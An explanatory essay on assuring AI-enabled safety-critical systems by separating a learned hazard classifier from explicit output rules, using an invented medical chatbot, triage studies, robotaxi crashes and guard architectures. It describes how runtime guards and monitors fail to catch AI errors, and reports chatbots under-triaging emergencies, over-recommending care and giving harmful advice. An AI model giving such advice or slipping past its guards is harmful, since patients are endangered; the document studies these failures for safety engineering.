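# Separating hazard classification from decisions about permitted outputs in AI-enabled dependable systems, and building a safety argument from the parts

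## The two functions and the reasons for separating them

Some computer systems can hurt people when they fail, and a growing number of these contain a machine-learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. In some of them, designers divide the safety work between two components. A hazard classifier, usually machine-learned, assigns the current situation, request or draft output to a hazard class. A set of governance rules, usually explicit, then maps that class and its context to the permitted outputs, which are the answers the system may give or the actions it may take. In a self-driving car, for example, the classifier might label an object ahead as a pedestrian, and a rule might then forbid any speed at which the car could not stop in time.

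"Classification" here means judging a situation while the system runs, not sorting AI products into legal risk categories. "Governance" means runtime rules on outputs, rather than oversight by company boards or states. This pair of terms is not standard. Engineers often make much the same division when they write about perception and action guards, doers and checkers, monitors, or guardrail models and policies.

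The split does not by itself make a system safer. If the classifier picks the wrong class, even a good rule permits the wrong output. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" of the world. They add that checks make a system more complex and can introduce failures of their own. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists proofs, test statistics, simulations and field records as useful evidence, none of which automatically implies that the complete system is safe. The split gives engineers parts they can reason about, but they still have to show how the evidence about those parts supports the safety of the whole system.

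### Faults, hazards and assurance cases

Bloomfield and Rushby's report sets out the settled vocabulary of dependable systems. A *failure* occurs when a system departs from its specified or expected behaviour. Its cause is a *fault*, such as a broken sensor or a design mistake. The fault produces an *error*, an incorrect value in the system's internal state, which can lead to a failure. The distinction between error and failure matters because a system can sometimes detect and correct an error before it causes a failure. Engineers call this fault tolerance.

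A *hazard* is a circumstance that carries an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Hazards can come from broken parts or from unforeseen interactions between components that all work as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby count many of the worst accidents of recent decades as "system failures" of the second type, or as mixtures in which one component's fault triggered a system failure. *Dependability* is their umbrella term for safety, security, reliability and similar properties.

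*Assurance* is the work of justifying a claim that a system will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only at a very low rate, stated as a number. An *assurance case* is a document that sets out this justification as a structured argument supported by evidence.

Testing alone would take too long to show that critical systems are reliable enough. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Critical functions in commercial aircraft must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, so the tests would have to run for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also examine how the system works and why it should contain few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that when this gives strong prior confidence, *n* failure-free hours can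 support a prediction for about 10*n* more. Much of the case for separating the two functions is that engineers can examine some components in this way but cannot yet examine others.

### An invented medical chatbot

The running example is an invented chatbot that gives medical advice to the public. It builds on a triage chatbot in *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, a white paper that the University of York announced in *New white paper* (2024). Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, found that systematic safety assurance methods made for such chatbots remain underdeveloped.

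The invented chatbot has three hazard classes, listed here from the most restrictive to the least.

| Hazard class | Example of a message | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency or self-harm | "My chest is tight and my left arm has gone numb" | A fixed message giving the numbers of the emergency services and a crisis line; transfer to a human |
| Medication question | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | Passages from approved patient leaflets; referral to a pharmacist |
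| General question | "How much sleep does a teenager need?" | Free text from a language model, with no diagnosis and no dose |

A language model drafts the free text. The classifier and the rules are separate from it and together form a guard, a component that checks another component's output at runtime and can block or replace it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, finds support in several recent tools for the principle that the generator should be separate from the trusted decision mechanism. The chatbot follows this principle and also separates the classifier from the rules within the decision mechanism.

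Suppose a user writes, "took a few too many of my heart pills by mistake, bit faint, is coffee ok?" This is an emergency, but it reads like a question about drugs and coffee, and the classifier labels it a medication question. The fault might be a training set with too few overdoses described in casual language. The error is the wrong class in the system's memory. The failure occurs when the system sends a leaflet passage about caffeine to someone who needs an ambulance. This is a *miss*, in which a hazardous case is put in a less restrictive class than it belongs to. The opposite mistake is a *false restriction*, such as sending the emergency message to a student who asks how heart attacks develop. A single false restriction is a nuisance, but frequent ones may lead users to ignore the message.

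Real systems make both mistakes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 60 clinical vignettes, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool advised a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care, it recommended more care than necessary. The emergency figure has limited generality because the 64 responses came from two scenarios, and one asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed no emergencies in a supplementary test of textbook cases such as stroke.

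Newer models do better, though they were tested on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

### Why designers make the split

Whether a user is having an emergency is a question of fact. Physicians can use guidelines to agree on an answer, as three of them did for the ChatGPT Health vignettes, and a blood test or an ambulance record may later confirm it. What a chatbot may tell that user depends instead on the law, the operator's duties and how much risk people will accept, so it cannot be determined from medical records.

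When one model both classifies the hazard and decides what to output, it can recognise a hazard and still give the wrong advice, at a point that nobody checks. In the asthma scenario, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the model described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not ventilating well, but still recommended waiting. In a split system, a rule could attach the emergency message to that sign, and the language model would have no later step at which to discount it. This example calls for some caution, because the explanation a model writes need not match the computation that produced its advice. However, the respiratory study scored recognition and advice separately and also found a small difference. ChatGPT-5.5 fully recognised the warning signs in 44 of the 50 high-risk cases and gave acceptable advice in 42.

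*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) shows the same division in mathematical form. In its design for a health chatbot's safety filter, a classifier gives each message a risk score *p* between 0 and 1, and the designers choose two thresholds, *t*<sub>lo</sub> and *t*<sub>hi</sub>. The filter blocks the message if *p* ≥ *t*<sub>hi</sub>, allows it if *p* ≤ *t*<sub>lo</sub>, and asks for review or clarification in between. The score is an estimate about the message that can be tested against data, and more training data would improve it. That data would not determine the thresholds, which depend on how many misses the operator will tolerate to avoid a given number of false restrictions.

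The two questions call for different experts and different evidence. For the chatbot's classifier, clinicians label example messages, and statisticians estimate from a fresh sample how often the classifier misses an emergency. For the rules, a pharmacist, a lawyer and a safety engineer can debate each line of the table without knowing anything about neural networks. Their evidence includes a check that every class has a rule, a proof that no rule permits a dose in the emergency class, and a set of scenarios from someone who did not write the rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns against collapsing such different forms of evidence into a single confidence score. Separate components make it easier to keep the evidence separate, and each specialist can then review the part of the assurance case, called a component subcase, that falls within their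 competence.

The strongest reason for separating the two functions is probably that explicit rules are easier to inspect than a neural network. Training a network sets millions or billions of numerical weights by trial and adjustment. Developers hope that a network that works on its training examples will work on similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee it. By contrast, if the chatbot's rules depend on the hazard class, whether the user is a minor, and whether a human has already joined the conversation, there are twelve combinations, and a reviewer can quickly read them all. Safety engineers have long kept the parts that control hazards separate from those that deliver general functions, so that whatever needs the most assurance stays small and simple.

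Readable rules can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to control the tools that AI agents may call, acknowledges that a wrong rule or a missing exception can produce an incorrect decision. Bloomfield and Rushby recall a related problem with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules could each be reasonable but inconsistent or incomplete as a set.

A documented limit protects users only if the running system enforces it. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa to people with eating disorders. Reddy and Reddy describe it as scripted and rule-based, with no generative AI. In May 2023 an activist published evidence that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins, and the association suspended it the next day. The advice contradicted Tessa's documented limits. Reddy and Reddy suspect that someone had changed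 the content, or that a vendor had updated it, without rigorous review, and they note that no final check compared outgoing text with the limits.

Rules are also quicker to change. If a regulator forbids chatbots to discuss a certain drug, the operator of the invented chatbot edits one row of the table and reviews the edit. Changing a policy that has been trained into a classifier takes more work. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) gives the example of Constitutional Classifiers, for which developers generate training data from a written set of principles and then train one classifier for that fixed set. New principles would require new data and retraining. But a rule that treats pregnant users differently is useless until some component can recognise that a user is pregnant, which may well require retraining too. Some learned verifiers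 are also flexible, since they take their criteria as ordinary text at runtime.

The last reason for separating the two functions is that it helps investigators find which one failed after an accident. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) recounts how, on October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the robotaxi's software classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had run over the pedestrian from the front. The programmed response to a side impact was to pull out of the traffic lane. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her for 20 feet. Investigators could identify that the classification was wrong and that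 the response rule then ran as written.

That finding gives the engineers a starting point, but it doesn't show that the rule was adequate. The car moved off before the remote assistance team had time to assess the scene. A rule that held the car still after any contact with a person, whatever the type of impact, would have prevented the dragging despite the misclassification, if the software had registered that the car had hit a person. Separating the two functions therefore made the misclassification easier to find, but the best repair may be to change the rule.

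ChatGPT Health has a crisis banner that links users to a suicide helpline. For one patient who reported suicidal thoughts, Ramaswamy and colleagues saw the banner in all 16 responses when the message described symptoms alone, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. An outside observer cannot tell whether the system failed to detect the risk, or detected it and applied a bad rule. If a log recorded the hazard class and the rule separately, an investigator could find out in minutes.

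### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

These reasons stem from a disagreement about how far to rely on a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives. Engineers who take the *dependability* perspective try to minimise their trust in AI and surround it with simpler components that they can assure by conventional means. Those who take the *trustworthiness* perspective try to assure the AI itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. A design can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much "credit" its assurance case takes for the AI's good behaviour, from none at the dependability end to full credit at the trustworthiness end.

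Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make a similar distinction, using the phrases in their title. Their models are the nuclear plant, where a conventional trip system shuts down the reactor whatever the control system does, and the railway, where signals go to "stop" when equipment fails. If the control system of such a plant uses AI, the AI's mistakes will trigger shutdowns. These cost money, but they are a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, so the AI usually needs much less rigorous assurance. It can even keep learning in service, because it is a black box in the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, use the same phrases and go further, calling the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem".

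The best argument for the dependability end is that a good record provides little information about rare failures, and this holds even if the AI is good at its job. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an illustration from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both fail seriously about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the engineers of the first system will have seen practically all of its faults and can fix them. The engineers of the second will have seen about 1% of its faults, and fixing those will hardly change the failure rate. If learned systems resemble the second system, as Bloomfield and Rushby believe, then fixing observed failures increases assurance very slowly, and an independent guard that can stop the harm whatever its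 cause is very valuable.

A strong argument for instead making the AI itself trustworthy is that something has to perceive the hazard. A conventional geofence can keep a drone inside its airspace with ordinary navigation equipment, but no conventional instrument can detect a pedestrian's intentions or recognise an overdose in a casually worded message. Guards without machine learning tend to act late and abruptly, and to miss whole types of hazard. For example, the American Automobile Association found existing automatic emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A word list for the chatbot would have the same weakness, because people in danger do not use only the words on the list.

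Guards can also waste the AI's strengths. Winther and Fredriksen favour safe use over safe AI, but they admit that a monitor on an AI's outputs will discard any answer it does not accept, even one better than a conventional program could produce. They also accept that AI may be the only realistic option in some applications, such as autonomous driving. Not every system needs the level of confidence required for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that statistically valid testing might be enough where failures do not threaten lives at a high rate, provided someone justifies the assumptions behind the testing.

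The invented chatbot falls between the two ends. Its rules can be assured conventionally, by inspection and proof, but they depend on a classifier that cannot be assured this way, so the assurance case must rely partly on a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby call such designs "unassuredly guarded". The split narrows the claim that rests on machine learning from "this chatbot gives safe advice" to something like "this classifier misses no more than a stated fraction of emergencies", which people can at least measure. It also shows which components have Winther and Fredriksen's freedom to keep learning. The operator could replace the language model every month without changing the emergency response, because that model writes nothing in the emergency class. Retraining the classifier, however, puts its miss rate in doubt each time, so the operator could not replace it as freely.

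## Deciding which judgements belong to the classifier and which to the rules

A machine-learning team usually settles three things on its own: the list of hazard classes, the instructions for labelling examples, and the decision threshold (the score above which a case counts as hazardous). All three depend partly on how bad different mistakes would be, which complicates the natural approach of giving questions of fact to the classifier and questions of value to the rules.

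### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the chatbot must either send the emergency message or answer normally, and let *p* be the probability that the user is having an emergency. Let *C*<sub>miss</sub> be the cost of answering normally in an emergency, and *C*<sub>restriction</sub> the cost of sending the emergency message when there is none. Correct responses cost nothing. Over many cases with the same *p*, answering normally costs *p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub> on average, and restricting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>restriction</sub>. Restricting is cheaper when

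*p* × *C*<sub>miss</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>restriction</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>restriction</sub> / (*C*<sub>restriction</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false restriction, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01.

Suppose the classifier gives the message about the heart pills a probability of 0.08 of being an emergency, 0.85 of being a medication question and 0.07 of being a general question. A missed emergency counts as 99 false restrictions, so answering normally has an expected loss of 0.08 × 99, or 7.92, while restricting has an expected loss of 0.92. The chatbot should therefore send the emergency message, even though a medication question is more than ten times as likely.

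The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false restriction. Software that reports the likelier of two classes has a threshold of 0.5, which implies that an unanswered overdose is as bad as an unneeded helpline number. Probably nobody on the team believes that, but the software's default set the threshold without anyone having to decide how bad each error is.

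Adding a third option, asking a clarifying question, produces two thresholds, like those in Reddy and Reddy's filter. If asking carries a loss of *C*<sub>ask</sub> and the reply always settles the matter, asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* lies between *C*<sub>ask</sub>/*C*<sub>miss</sub> and 1 − *C*<sub>ask</sub>/*C*<sub>restriction</sub>. If the loss from asking is a fifth of the loss from a false restriction, this band runs from about 0.002 to 0.8. Assuming that the reply always settles the matter is optimistic for an overdose, because the delay is itself dangerous and the user may never reply.

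No data set contains the figure of 99. Even counting deaths involves a choice of values, as the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) illustrates with American coal mines. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand employees. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. Deciding how bad a miss is raises similar questions, such as whether missing an overdose is worse when the user is sixteen than when the user is eighty.

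The classifier should therefore report a calibrated score, and the rules' owners should set the threshold. "Calibrated" means that among cases with a score of 0.01, about one in a hundred is hazardous. If 3% of the messages with a score of 0.008 were emergencies, a threshold of 0.01 would let through messages that should be restricted, given how the operator weighs misses against false alarms. Certifying the classifier includes testing its calibration. If it passes, the operator can later decide that a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm and lower the threshold to 0.005 without changing the classifier.

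### Values in the class list and the labels

A threshold can be applied only to classes that someone has already defined. Bloomfield and Rushby treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. People can estimate this, but calling a risk "unacceptable", and so a hazard, is a judgement about values. In an example from *Understanding Risk*, pollution regulators can define the hazard as dioxins, a narrow group of compounds, or as the thousands of compounds that contain chlorine and carbon. Toxicology informs that choice but doesn't settle it, and the chemical industry has a great deal at stake.

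Under the chatbot's three-class list, the message "how few calories can I live on?" is a general question. From someone with anorexia it may be a sign of relapse, and the Tessa case is an example of a careless answer. Without a class for eating disorders, no rule can treat the message differently. Whoever wrote the list has in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that this harm does not need a rule. According to the National Academies, risk analysts commonly justify such short lists by arguing that protection against the few worst outcomes will also protect against the others. The Academies find this increasingly doubtful as the outcomes of concern widen to include, for example, anxiety and depression.

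Examples can define a class as much as words do. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) set out to certify a bound on the probability that a language model with a narrow job, such as a health chatbot, produces a "forbidden" output. Forbidden outputs include off-topic answers that pose some risk, but not harmless ones such as meaningless strings. Nobody can list every forbidden output, so the researchers test against a finite collection. The people who choose the examples in that collection are deciding what the certificate covers.

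Two kinds of situation need separate classes only if the rule owners would permit different outputs in them, so medical emergencies and self-harm can share a class in the chatbot. It helps for the rule owners to identify the distinctions they need first. The classifier team can then say which of those distinctions a model can make.

A long dispute over rat livers, described in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), suggests that labelling is less like plain observation than it looks. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists classified the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the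 1990 reading used revised categories meant to make such judgements clearer, but still had to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but understate the danger, and calling them all malignant has the opposite effect. Regulators relied on the pathologists' counts, and Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading. Hiding each animal's dose from the pathologists normally helps by spreading their errors evenly across the groups. It could not fully work here because the high-dose animals, which had most of the borderline growths, also had visible signs of poisoning in their livers.

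Clinicians who label messages for the chatbot will meet borderline cases too. Telling them "if in doubt, choose emergency" puts part of the cost ratio into the training data. The classifier then learns to estimate the probability that a cautious clinician would choose "emergency", which is higher than the probability of an emergency. If the rule owners also apply a threshold of 0.01, they count the same caution twice, and nobody can say what ratio the whole system implements. Developers can cause the same problem by giving emergencies extra weight in training, which tends to raise emergency scores.

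A better instruction asks a factual question, such as "would this person need emergency care within the hour?", and the team keeps every clinician's answer, so that a four-to-three split is recorded as doubt rather than as a plain "no". Someone still has to choose the one-hour limit. Some language-model classifiers take a written policy as input, which makes such choices easier to find and edit.

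### Can any classification be free of values?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) points out that no evidence verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. By the same reasoning, a classifier that outputs only the label "medication question" has a built-in judgement about how serious different mistakes would be, whether or not its developers intended one.

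One reply is that scientists should report only a probability and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. That is the design recommended above, with a score in place of a label. Rudner answers that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the scientist still has to weigh how serious it would be to be wrong.

This does not convincingly describe a running classifier, which computes 0.08 without anybody deciding that the evidence for 0.08 is sufficient. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion with a more general account of the form in which scientists must communicate their results. Rudner's answer does apply when engineers release the classifier, because they then accept that its scores are accurate enough, and how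 accurate is enough depends on the consequences of errors. With a threshold of 0.01, reporting 0.005 when the true figure is 0.02 could lead to a death, but reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 would not change the decision.

Douglas's objection is harder to answer. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin held that weighing the consequences of error is not the scientist's job, and McMullin assigned it to the people who apply the science. Douglas replies that those people often cannot do it, because scientists also risk error when they choose methods and classify data, and decision-makers never learn of these choices. Similarly, a rule owner who receives a score of 0.08 cannot see the labelling instruction behind it. Moving the threshold out of the classifier therefore removes one value judgement but leaves others in it.

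Douglas also accepts the philosopher Carl Hempel's point that a value judgement is never evidence that a hypothesis is true or false. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence to demand, but they cannot change what the evidence shows. An operator who is tired of complaints about needless emergency messages may raise the threshold and defend that decision openly, but may not ask clinicians to relabel the messages.

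### The precedent in chemical regulation

US regulators of toxic chemicals have worked with a similar division for four decades. After disputes in the 1970s over substances such as saccharin and asbestos, Congress asked for a study of whether to separate risk analysis from policymaking. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book, defines *risk assessment* as using the factual base to define the health effects of exposure to a hazard. *Risk management* is weighing the policy alternatives and choosing a regulatory action, taking social, economic and political concerns into account. The classifier corresponds roughly to assessment and the rules to management.

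The committee accepted that assessment involves policy. At many points the evidence is incomplete and assessors have to choose between plausible ways of filling the gap, such as different mathematical models for estimating the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and blamed some of the controversy on people confusing them with management decisions. It recommended a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, written assessments that state the basis for each choice, and guidelines that fix the choices in advance for all federal agencies. But it rejected the proposal to move assessors into a separate organisation, because this would add nothing to scientific knowledge and would disrupt communication that assessors and managers both needed.

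Some readers nevertheless took the distinction as a reason to keep the two groups apart. In *Distortions of the 'Mis-Read' Book*, a member of the committee complains that people have misinterpreted its recommendation on separation. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) keeps the conceptual distinction but rejects the idea that assessors should be shielded from the decisions their work supports. By then, major assessments of some chemicals were taking more than ten years. The 2008 committee argued that without a well-defined decision to inform, an assessment often has no clear stopping point. It recommended beginning with the options for reducing a risk and then asking which assessments would help choose between them. Managers' preferences were still not allowed to influence the results. Starting the chatbot's class list from its outputs follows the same order.

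In the National Academies' summary of the 2008 report, the committee also criticised "missing or implicit defaults", assumptions that had become routine but weren't in any guideline. Chemicals that hadn't been studied enough were often left out of assessments, so decisions were made as if they were harmless. A classifier can have the same default if it assigns most messages unlike its training data to the "general question" class.

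The precedent is imperfect because regulators can spend years discussing one chemical, while a guard has perhaps a fraction of a second for each message. The classifier team and the rule owners therefore have to hold their discussions before release and record what they agree.

### Owners and written reasons

The division between classifier and rules can work without separating facts from values if each judgement has a named owner who writes it down with the reasons. Rudner came close to this position. He thought objectivity requires scientists at least to be precise about the value judgements in an inquiry, and that making them unconsciously leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control". The record for the chatbot might look like this.

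| Judgement | Owner | What the owner writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard classes exist | Rule owners, on the classifier team's advice about what a model can detect | The reason for each class, and the harms they knowingly left out |
| What counts as an emergency in a borderline message | Lead clinician | The labelling instructions, with every labeller's separate answer |
| How much worse a miss is than a false restriction | Rule owners | The ratio, the resulting threshold and the date |
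| How accurate the scores must be | Safety engineer, on the statistician's advice | The largest tolerable error near the threshold |

The record does not make 99 the right number, but critics can use it to find out whom to argue with. It will omit any judgement the team made without noticing, so people from outside the team should read it. The National Academies describe how, after the Chernobyl accident, British officials assured sheep farmers in Cumbria that their lambs would be contaminated for only a few weeks. The officials' scientific advisers had assumed that soil would quickly lock up the radioactive caesium, as the clay soils of southern England do. Cumbria's acidic soils did not, and the contamination lasted much longer. A clinician who has never read teenagers' messages could make a similar mistake in a labelling instruction, and a youth worker might catch it.

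### What the classifier should report

A single label is the simplest thing to pass to the rules. The chatbot's rules then need to cover only the twelve combinations of class and context, and an investigator can read the log without any statistics. But the label doesn't show the threshold, and for the heart-pills message it would also leave out the 8% chance of an emergency. A team that wants labels can still make the threshold a setting that only the rule owners may change.

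A score for each class keeps that information, and the rule owners can use a lower threshold for children. But the safety argument then depends on calibration, which is hardest to check for rare classes because they have few examples. People can also misread the scores. For example, 0.03 looks reassuringly small even when the threshold is 0.01.

The classifier could instead report the set of classes it cannot rule out, in this case "emergency or medication question", and the rules would follow the most restrictive class in the set. Three classes can form seven such sets, so with the same context the reviewer has 28 combinations to read, which is still manageable. Statistical methods can build sets that contain the right class in a stated share of cases, but the rule owners must choose that share and should set a separate one for emergencies. If emergencies make up 1% of messages, sets that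 contain the right class 99% of the time overall could still miss every emergency. An uncertain classifier will also produce large sets, which lead to many false restrictions.

None of these reports can show that a message is unlike anything the classifier has learned to judge. Because the probabilities for the three classes must add up to one, the classifier may give 0.95 to "general question" for a message in a language missing from its training data. If it can return "unknown" instead, someone has to write a rule for such messages, rather than leaving them in one of the three classes by default. Emde and colleagues built a filter with a similar output. It compares the probability that the main model gives to a drafted answer with the probability from a small "guide" model, trained only on text about the permitted topic. If the main model's probability is too much higher, the filter rejects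 the draft, and after a set number of rejections it returns "Abstained". The cut-off again trades wrongly rejected answers against wrongly accepted ones, so it needs an owner as well. The rules determine what the system does next. The chatbot can hand the conversation to a human, but a car on a motorway cannot simply stop whenever its classifier returns "unknown".

For the chatbot, the best choice is probably a score for each class and a separate "unknown" signal. The rule owners' thresholds convert the scores into one of the three classes before the system looks up the permitted outputs. "Unknown" has its own row in the table, so the reviewer has sixteen combinations to read instead of twelve. The contract between the two components specifies the exact format of the scores and the signal, and the log keeps the raw scores.

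## Choosing an architecture

A good classifier and good rules don't protect people if engineers connect them badly. The architecture determines where the guard gets its information, which outputs it can override, and whether a failure that causes the AI to make an error also disables the guard.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight system architectures. They start from the idea that anything that acts effectively in the world needs a model of it. The *local model* describes the current surroundings, which for a car are the road layout, other vehicles, and pedestrians and their apparent intentions. The *domain model* describes how such things behave, including braking distances and human reaction times. A perception component builds the local model from sensor data, and an action component uses both models to choose what the system does. The hazard classifier's job is similar to perception,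 and the governance rules contain hand-written knowledge about which actions are safe.

Engineers can often write and check a domain model by hand, as with braking, where the physics is well understood. The local model is much harder to check, because the system has no independent record of what is on the road. The designs therefore differ mainly in whether the guard relies on the same AI-built local model as the component it checks. In the table, an "action guard" is conventional software that checks proposed actions against a local model, and a "backup" is a conventional guard that does its own sensing without AI.

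| Architecture | What checks the AI | Source of the guard's picture | What engineers can assure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None | Nothing, by the standards of critical systems |
| 2 | Backup | Conventional sensing | The limits that the backup enforces |
| 3 | Action guard | The AI's own local model | The guard's logic, but not the protection it gives |
| 4 | Action guard and backup | The AI's model for the guard, conventional sensing for the backup | The backup's limits, probably with fewer interventions |
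| 5 | Action guard | A separate local model from a different AI | The guard's logic, but not the protection it gives |
| 6 | Action guard | One local model built by several different AI perception systems | The whole system, weakly |
| 7 | Action guard and backup | As in 6 for the guard, conventional sensing for the backup | The backup's limits, with some assurance that it will seldom act |
| 8 | Action guard and several backups | As in 7, plus a detector that picks the backup for the conditions | As in 7, if engineers can assure the detector |

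### Guards that work without AI

Architecture 1 has no guard, so any confidence in the system has to come from confidence in the AI. Architecture 2 adds a backup, which suits the geofenced drone mentioned earlier. If the drone leaves its specified airspace, a conventional guidance system takes over from the AI. The guard needs only the drone's position, so it is unaffected even if the AI misreads everything the drone passes. The resulting safety claim is strong, but it covers only leaving the airspace, not hitting another drone inside it.

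A self-driving car has no such boundary. Its hazards are other road users, and the usual backup is radar linked to emergency braking. Engineers can assure this backup, but it is crude and has the gaps described earlier. One US study sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which were forward collisions. Emergency braking also doesn't prevent a robotaxi from blocking an ambulance, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

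The backup also affects how the car drives when nothing is wrong. Suppose the AI correctly calculates that a lane change is safe, but the manoeuvre would bring the car close enough to another vehicle to trigger the brakes. The AI then has to choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid setting off the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby counter that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second, since the only useful responses are braking and swerving. A few simple guards might then be enough, provided engineers could show that the guards would always pick the right response. But these interventions would be late and abrupt, which passengers may not accept.

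Designers can sometimes change the job so that a simple guard is enough. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share the road, but not to run on its own isolated track. The invented chatbot could have a similarly simple backup, a line above every reply showing the emergency number. This needs no classifier, and ordinary software tests can confirm that the line appears. However, most users have no emergency and will learn to ignore it, and it would not stop the chatbot from sending a leaflet about caffeine to someone who has taken too many heart pills.

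### Guards that share the AI's picture

Architecture 3 has an action guard that uses the AI's own local model. Even if engineers have proved that the guard applies its stopping-distance rule correctly, their proof assumes that the model is accurate. The guard will still permit a dangerous speed whenever the perception system misses a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several published safety systems for cars for this weakness, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which aims to avoid creating dangerous situations, and REDriver, which checks planned routes against Chinese traffic laws.

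A fatal crash in Arizona on March 18, 2018 shows how a local model can go wrong even when the sensors work. An Uber self-driving car hit a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, the software changed the class to "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" at 4.2. It alternated between the two until 2.7 seconds before impact, then switched to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the class kept changing, the tracking software never determined where she was heading. Even a perfect rule for comparing her path with the car's would have had no path to compare. Bloomfield and Rushby call this car's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They wrote in 2025 that developers had adopted better methods, but that nobody knew how to assure them.

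A guard with a shared picture is still useful in front of a backup, as in Architecture 4. It cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed, but it can stop the AI from driving at one whom the system has detected, so the backup has to act less often. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement, with a limitation system between the control system and the shutdown system described earlier. The limitation system keeps the plant running within safe bounds. Only the shutdown system has to meet the safety target, but the limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of costly shutdowns.

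### Giving the guard a different AI

In Architecture 5, the guard has its own AI perception system, so an error in the main system's picture of its surroundings won't necessarily appear in the guard's. The guard's picture can also be simpler. The main system has to detect whether an object is a cyclist and which way the cyclist is looking, but the guard could treat everything as an unnamed object and keep the car out of a box around it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the difference between the two pictures to improve safety, but they don't count this design as assurable, because neither picture is assured and nothing compares them.

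The invented chatbot has this architecture. The language model reads the user's message to draft a reply, and a separate classifier reads the same message for the guard. If each misreads one emergency in a hundred, their errors must be independent for the two rates to be multiplied. A casually worded message about an overdose may confuse both. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no feasible way to demonstrate independence strong enough for critical systems, because some situations are hard for any perception system to interpret.

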